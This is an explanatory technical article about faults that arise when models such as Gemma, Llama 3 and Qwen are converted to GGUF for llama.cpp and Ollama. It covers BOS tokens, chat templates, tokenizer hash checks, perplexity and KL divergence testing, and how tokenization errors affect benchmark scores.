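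Gemma 3n, a small Gemma model from 2025, had several problems that people found hard to tell apart. In *Gemma 3n fixes for GGUFs and Ollama*, shimmyshimmer announced two repairs to Unsloth's files. One setting had been stored as a decimal number instead of an integer, which made it awkward for Ollama to read. A large table of token vectors also seemed to need about 8 bits per weight, because Ollama's engine stopped with errors on versions with fewer bits. Unsloth's *Gemma 3n* later corrected this second claim, reporting that several 4- and 5-bit formats also worked. Only Ollama users had to download the files again.

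In the same discussion, the developer ikawrakow reported a problem in llama.cpp itself. Perplexity on a standard Wikipedia text was 19.5 after the first block and 2,914,256 after the second. After that, the program printed "nan" ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation. Quantization could not be the cause, because files with 16-bit weights failed too. When ikawrakow reduced the batch size, the perplexity stayed finite but ended at 35.3. One participant thought about 12 would be typical for a model of this size.

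Daniel Han suggested that perplexity might be a poor measure for models that also handle images and sound. ikawrakow replied that in his experience invalid values had always meant a bug. Another user's results supported him, because the same model should give similar results on different hardware, but its perplexity stayed between about 30 and 40 on the CPU and rose into the millions on the GPU. A participant later reported that the invalid values had gone. The discussion does not explain the high finite values, which may have had another cause.

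The FP16 number format caused a clearer fault in Gemma 4's image and audio input. A separate GGUF file holds the weights that turn pictures and sound into vectors for the model. FP16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and sums of many products can exceed that limit even if every stored weight is far below it. Daniel Han (danielhanchen on Hugging Face, 2026) fixed this for the 12-billion-parameter model by storing one array of weights in 32-bit format. The fix was in the uploaded file, so anyone with the old FP16 version had to download it again.

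### Prompt format

The first Gemma depended heavily on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The Han brothers gave the model a knock-knock joke. With the BOS token it correctly answered "Gemma who?", and without it "Knock knock." When they kept the token but left out a line break before the reply, the model wrote that a complete response would follow. Google's technical report on Gemma had a mistake in its description of the format, which made it harder for people to use the format correctly.

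Two BOS tokens can also cause trouble. A chat template often puts the token into the text, and the tokenizer then adds another when it converts the text into IDs. Han (2024) explained in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* that many people had unknowingly fine-tuned Llama 3 on examples with two BOS tokens, and that the model was less accurate when they later ran it with one. Han gave no figures for the loss in accuracy. The same can happen with Mistral and Gemma models. The fault lies with whoever prepared the training data. A contributor added a warning to llama.cpp for prompts that contain the token twice.

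A careful comparison with the reference implementation first led the developers to choose the wrong BOS setting for Gemma 4. ngxson set the converter not to request the token because the chat template already supplied it. A reviewer objected that some uses, such as plain text completion, involve no chat template, but gave way when ngxson answered that the Hugging Face tokenizer did not add the token either. Four days later, ggerganov (2026) reversed the decision in *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4*.

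Gerganov also made llama.cpp correct the setting in older files, so a program update could fix this conversion fault. A log that ericxhc posted in *Weird result with gemma-4-E4B-i1-GGUF:Q4_K_M with llama.cpp* shows the program making this correction as it loads a model, and also correcting the type of one token. The model still printed the same reserved token over and over. According to Unsloth's release notes, a fix to llama.cpp's code for Nvidia GPUs stopped similar output, but ericxhc had a Mac, so that fix could not have helped.

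Unsloth nevertheless asked users to download its Gemma 4 files again, citing seven changes to llama.cpp, and insisted that it had not caused the faults. Judging by their titles, only the change for the BOS setting affected the converter. Remaking the files may still have been justified, because Unsloth runs a model on sample text to decide how precisely to store each part, and a fault in llama.cpp at that stage can permanently affect the file.

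llama.cpp also mishandled Gemma 4's format for tools. A model with tools can ask a program to run a search or a command, and receives the result as part of the conversation. llama.cpp put these results in the user's turn, although Google's guide places them in the model's turn. It also did not stop at one of the tokens that should end the model's output. *common : add gemma 4 specialized parser* (aldehir, 2026) corrected both faults on April 4.

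aldehir also found that Google's template contradicted Google's own guide. The guide tells developers to keep the model's reasoning between tool calls, but the template removed it. aldehir wrote an alternative template that keeps it, and two users reported much better results, one of them after only two exchanges.

Other complaints in that discussion were unrelated to llama.cpp. Users of the coding agent Pi found that the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 rarely reasoned before it answered. The user sashoism ran Google's 16-bit weights in Transformers and saw the same behaviour. The probability that the model would close its reasoning section immediately was 99.999% with the BOS token and 62% without it. Removing the token might therefore have looked like a fix, but it only moved the model away from its intended format.

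Ollama users could receive a different chat template from the one in the GGUF file. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a 2026 forum discussion, a user found the full template intact in one of bartowski's Gemma 4 files. But when Ollama downloaded the model from Hugging Face, it got a separate 159-byte template that covered only a system message, one user message and the reply. This template had no instructions for tools, reasoning or images, so a simple chat might work while a coding agent failed.

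Files from several other uploaders had the same problem, so a mistake by bartowski is unlikely. Ollama uses a different template language, and the most probable explanation in the discussion is that Hugging Face's automatic translation replaced the complicated template with a generic one. Remaking the GGUF file would not have fixed this. Ollama's own version of Gemma 4 avoids the problem because Ollama builds the prompt with code written for the model.

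Uploaders sometimes deliberately alter a publisher's template to make it work in a particular program. Unsloth used to rewrite parts of the GLM templates so that LM Studio and llama.cpp's command-line program could read them, according to its *GLM 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 Quality of Life updates*. llama.cpp's server then had trouble with one of the rewritten expressions, and Unsloth reversed the change.

llama.cpp's server had its own formatting fault with pictures. The user tugot17 noticed that two vision models gave different answers in the server and in Hugging Face's software, while llama.cpp's command-line tool matched Hugging Face exactly. The server treated the marker for an image as ordinary text and joined it to the neighbouring text with a line break. llama.cpp's *mtmd : chat : Fix extra \n between text and media marker*, from early 2026, gave image markers a type of their own and removed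 the break. The number of input tokens then agreed with Hugging Face's, and so did the output.

A faithful conversion also copies the publisher's mistakes. When Microsoft released Phi-4, its tokenizer settings specified the wrong end-of-reply token. Willison writes in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had seen the real end marker appear as stray text after the model's answers. Unsloth found this error in January 2025, along with a template that added an extra prompt for the assistant, and published corrected GGUF files while Microsoft was still reviewing the changes.

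Publishers also revise their templates long after release. On July 24, 2026, danielhanchen added an official update of Google's chat template to Unsloth's files for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. To get the update, anyone with an older copy has to download the file again or pass the new template to llama.cpp at startup.

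## How mismatches are detected and how much they cost

Users found several of the faults described above only because an answer looked odd. llama.cpp's developers also have checks that compare token IDs or probabilities with those of the original software, but each check misses some faults.

### The converter's hash check

Since #6920, the conversion script has recognised a BPE model's splitting rule from a hash of its tokenizer's output. The code for this, which llama.cpp's *convert_hf_to_gguf_update.py* generates, works in four steps:

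1. The script loads the model's original tokenizer through Transformers and encodes a fixed test string.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the list of token IDs. This is a 64-character fingerprint that changes completely if a single ID changes.
3. It looks for the hash in a list of known ones, each of which has a name, such as `llama-bpe`.
4. If it finds the hash, it writes the name into the GGUF file. Otherwise it prints a warning and stops with an error.

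The developers filled the test string with text that is awkward to tokenize: mixed spaces, tabs and line breaks, emoji, runs of one to eight 3s, repeated punctuation, Khmer, Chinese and Bulgarian text, and contractions with odd capitals such as "We'Ve". The first version, in *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization*, covered ten models. A 2026 version lists 70 tokenizers, plus 16 precomputed hashes. Adding a tokenizer name also requires code in llama.cpp itself, as a reviewer had to point out in llama.cpp's *Add phi-2 tokenizer*.

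A match means only that two tokenizers gave the same IDs for this one string. Those IDs depend on the vocabulary, merges and special tokens as well as the splitting rule, so models that share a rule can have different hashes. The Falcon-H1 models use four tokenizers across their sizes, so they need four hashes for one pre-tokenizer name. One GLM-4 model has two hashes, and a developer left the comment "why?" beside them.

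Two tokenizers get the same hash if they differ only on text that is not in the string. The Vietnamese place name "Cửa Việt", which llama.cpp once tokenized wrongly for Llama 3, is in a separate set of tests but not in the string. SentencePiece models have no hash, so this check could not have caught the wrong token types in the early Gemma files.

The check also never runs llama.cpp's own tokenizer. After #6920, newly converted MPT and Llama 3 files had the right pre-tokenizer names, but llama.cpp still split some text incorrectly for these models.

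### A wrong match and a refusal

In June 2024 the converter began to label some Llama 3 files as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 from another company. Programs with an older copy of llama.cpp did not support the name `smaug-bpe` and could not load the files. In *I've received a report of an issue with with loading these GGUFs*, grimjim used one of llama.cpp's scripts to change the name to `llama-bpe`, and the file loaded. On June 11 jim-plus opened issue #7881, which llama.cpp's *Issues* (2024) lists as an apparent "hash collision" of medium severity.

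A collision, in which different lists of IDs give the same SHA-256 hash, is practically impossible, so the lists were more likely identical. A few weeks earlier, the uploader bartowski1182 (2024) had added the Smaug name in pull request #7402, *Add Smaug 70B support to conversion*. During the review, jaime-m-p found that the original Llama 3 tokenizer puts a BOS token before the text and that Smaug's does not. The converter leaves special tokens on when it encodes the test string, so this difference alone changes the hash.

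Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer did not originally add the BOS token either. pcuenq changed this after the release, in *Update post-processor to add bos*. Converting a copy or derivative from before that change would produce Llama 3's IDs without the BOS token, as Smaug's tokenizer does. One participant in grimjim's discussion had guessed as much, suggesting that the result depended on when a model was "forked". If this explanation is right, the converter would have rejected such a copy before #7402, but once Smaug was in the list, it would have found a match and written the wrong model's name.

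The opposite failure appeared in 2026, when a user could not convert a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The converter stopped because the model's hash was not in its list, according to *The BPE pre-tokenizer was not recognized!*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum. Updating Transformers did not help. Neither did running the script that rebuilds the hash list, because the script covers only the models already named in it.

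The immediate cause was a missing entry, but nobody in the discussion established why this tokenizer had a new hash. Others suspected that the training software had changed or left out tokenizer files. They suggested converting the original model with the same version of llama.cpp, which would have shown whether the copy was damaged or the list was incomplete, but nobody posted a result. The user attributed the hash to Qwen's published base model, and llama.cpp's developers soon fixed the problem in a pull request for a different model, MiniCPM-V 4.6. Both facts suggest that the list was incomplete.

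Meanwhile the user had added the hash by hand under the name `qwen2`, and the conversion ran. Another participant had warned that a wrong name would be "worse than a clean failure", and `qwen2` may be the wrong name. According to pull request #22110, *unicode,test*, Qwen3.5's splitting rule keeps letters together with combining marks, the accents and vowel signs that Unicode stores as separate characters. Qwen 2's rule apparently groups letters only. If so, the hand-labelled file would work normally in English, but llama.cpp would split Hindi words at their vowel signs.

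### Comparing llama.cpp with the original tokenizer

To find errors in llama.cpp's own tokenizer, developers have to compare its token IDs with those from the original tokenizer. The simplest test does this for about 40 short strings, using the original's IDs stored in a file. It catches an error only if somebody has thought to include a string that triggers it. Even then, the error can remain. For example, *llama3 custom regex split* listed "Cửa Việt" among the strings but disabled it with the comment "llama-bpe fails on this".

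The same pull request, #6965, added the random-text test. It makes 10,000 texts in each of three ways:

- 300 to 400 invented words of one to seven characters, with accents, punctuation and irregular white space;
- 1,024 characters drawn at random from the model's vocabulary;
- 300 to 400 invented words, each made of one to three vocabulary tokens.

The test generated each text from a seed, so another developer could reproduce a failure exactly. It stopped at the first mismatch and printed the token IDs around it. The developers had also written a generator for random bytes but disabled it because llama.cpp failed.

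A later version, llama.cpp's *test-tokenizer-random.py*, continues after a mismatch and prints up to ten errors of each type. It tests every vocabulary entry, most assigned Unicode characters and all pairs of ASCII characters with spaces in various places. It also checks that token IDs decode to the right text. Because it treats the Transformers output as correct, it would count the disagreement between Gemma's two original tokenizers as an error in llama.cpp.

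Random text contains many strange combinations but few real words, so Gerganov also runs both tokenizers over WikiText-2, a large collection of English Wikipedia articles, and compares the two lists of IDs. He used this method to check pull request #7193, in which tonyfettes explained the fault with Vietnamese.

Llama 3's original tokenizer encodes "Việt" with a space before it as a single token, 101798. llama.cpp produced three tokens, 11655 for the space and "Vi", 26298 for "ệ" and 83 for "t". llama.cpp ignored the `ignore_merges` setting in Llama 3's tokenizer file. With this setting on, the tokenizer applies merges only to chunks that are not in the vocabulary. tonyfettes checked the tokenizer files of ten other BPE models or their variants and found the setting in none of them, which helps to explain why nobody had implemented it.

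Before the repair, the first difference in Gerganov's WikiText-2 output was at line 1,842,692. Each line holds one token ID, so the two tokenizers produced the same first 1,842,691 tokens. The output he posted shows only this difference, but there may have been others in the text. After the repair, the lists matched. llama.cpp also took 1.4 seconds instead of 6.1, because a lookup is faster than a series of joins.

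A long English text is still a poor test for Vietnamese, and a complete match can hide other errors. Smaug passed the WikiText-2 comparison in #7402, although Gerganov warned bartowski1182 that a pass "does not guarantee correctness". jaime-m-p then compared how llama.cpp and the original tokenizers handled the BOS token. Because of the default introduced in #6920, llama.cpp wrongly added one for Smaug and for three of the eight other tokenizers (GPT-2, StarCoder and Falcon). The short-string and random-text tests had missed this error because they compared IDs with special tokens switched off. The later random-text test switches them on.

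### Testing the arithmetic

All of these tests stop before the model calculates anything, so a model with the wrong activation function or a missing limit on its scores would still pass them. They also do not apply the chat template. Developers have to look at the model's output probabilities to test the arithmetic.

Perplexity needs only a text and the converted model. For a text of *N* tokens it is

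PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(*tᵢ*) ),

where *p*(*tᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. A value in the millions, like the one ikawrakow found for Gemma 3n, is clear proof of a fault. A value of 35 is harder to interpret unless someone knows what the original software scores on the same text. The figure is also an average per token, so a tokenizer fault that changes the number of tokens makes two perplexities hard to compare.

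The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence directly measures how much the converted model's predictions differ from the original's. A tester runs the original over a text and saves its probabilities at every position, then runs the converted model in llama.cpp on the same token IDs and averages the divergence over all positions.

The limit that llama.cpp at first left out for Gemma 4 makes a convenient example. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with raw scores of 30 and 24, and the limit is 30. The correct program gives them probabilities of 0.949 and 0.051. Without the limit they become 0.9975 and 0.0025. The divergence is

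0.949 · ln(0.949/0.9975) + 0.051 · ln(0.051/0.0025) ≈ −0.047 + 0.154 ≈ 0.11.

Both programs rank the same token first, so counting how often their top tokens agree would not reveal the mismatch. Perplexity could even mislead here. Whenever the text continues with that token, the faulty program scores better because it gave the token a probability of 0.9975 instead of 0.949.

If the reference probabilities come from a 16-bit GGUF file run in llama.cpp, any fault in llama.cpp's arithmetic affects both sets of probabilities, so comparing them may not reveal it. The comparison that pointed to a problem in GLM-4.7-Flash used vLLM, a separate program.

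KL divergence measured on ordinary text does not involve the chat template, so even a large set of measurements can miss a template fault. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) describes more than 150 KL divergence runs on files totalling 9 terabytes. The same update also fixed a chat template fault in tool calls that, according to Unsloth, affected every uploader's files.

### What unusual tokens cost

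Some users concluded that the Llama 3 faults had badly damaged the model, while others doubted that they mattered. The best evidence would be scores for the same GGUF model before and after a tokenizer repair, but #7193, for example, included only token IDs and timings. The Llama 4 scores mentioned earlier concern vLLM's arithmetic. Most measured evidence comes from experiments that deliberately gave models unusual tokens.

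The averages from Zheng and colleagues support the view that capable models tolerate unusual tokenization. Even when prompts were split into single-character tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. The models that scored higher with normal tokens also lost less.

The individual benchmarks are much less even. These are the changes in percentage points with randomly split prompts:

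| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (calculating from a passage) | −0.8 | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −3.7 | −11.6 | −16.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −5.0 | −19.2 | −4.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −1.8 | −14.1 | −37.4 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | −16.8 | −9.4 | −8.6 |

Qwen, the most robust model on average, fell from 72.4% to 55.6% on Winograd, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%. OLMo lost little on BoolQ but almost half its score on ARC-Challenge. Testing a converted model on only one benchmark could therefore make the damage look either small or severe.

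A real conversion fault changes far fewer tokens than these experiments did. Zheng and colleagues measured the size of a change by how many extra tokens it produced, and by that measure the `ignore_merges` fault was negligible in English. But this is a poor measure of faults in how digits are split, because the token boundaries can move without changing the count. For example, the old rule probably split 3333 into 33 and 33 instead of the correct 333 and 3, which is also two tokens.

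Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 1,000 additions and subtractions, such as 8492079913 + 4877278482, almost doubled when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead of the left. The model's normal tokenizer splits the first number into 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913 for the first number and 4, 877, 278 and 482 for the second. These groups correspond to billions, millions, thousands and units, so the model can add 913 and 482, keep 395 and carry 1.

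The result shows that grouping alone can move arithmetic scores by more than 30 points with the same weights. It doesn't measure how much the Llama 3 fault changed scores, because GPT-2's rule made no cuts inside a number and left the grouping to the joins. The direction of the change is also unpredictable. When Zheng and colleagues split code into single characters, the same model's accuracy at choosing the right description of the code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. A faulty conversion could therefore score better than the original on some tests, so a higher score would not prove that the conversion was correct.

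The evidence for robustness also comes from chat models. When base models received prompts split into single characters, at most 31.7% of the words they wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. People who use a base model to continue text or code therefore have less protection against mismatched tokens. A broken chat template might also weaken a chat model's protection, which seems to depend on separate turns, but the experiments did not combine a wrong template with wrong tokens.

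Special tokens are another exception. One user who tested pcuenq's change reported that it fixed fine-tuning of the base Llama 3, and that without the BOS token the training loss was high and the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, was infinite. This is a single report about training, but one missing token had a much larger effect than the averages for scrambled prompts would suggest.

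Both opinions about the damage can be right, because a fault's effect on an average score depends on how often the affected text occurs. Suppose a model correctly answers 700 of the 1,000 questions in a benchmark, and only 20 questions contain a number with more than three digits. If a fault makes the model fail ten of those 20 that it used to answer correctly, its score drops from 70% to 69%. The standard error of such a score is about 1.4 points, so most testers would attribute the drop to chance. But a bookkeeper who mostly asks about long numbers would find the model unreliable.

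The same applies to languages. The fault with "Việt" first showed up after more than 1.8 million tokens of English Wikipedia, but the word is part of Vietnam's name in Vietnamese, and a Vietnamese user might type it every day. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages with many small tokens, which suggests that a mismatch also harms such users more.

A benchmark average may not reflect fine-tuned behaviour at all. *You think you could re-quant with the regex fix?* describes a case in the Llama 3 dispute where a fixed reply learned in fine-tuning reappeared after a user replaced the splitting rule. No general benchmark tests for that reply, so a model could lose it completely and keep the same score.
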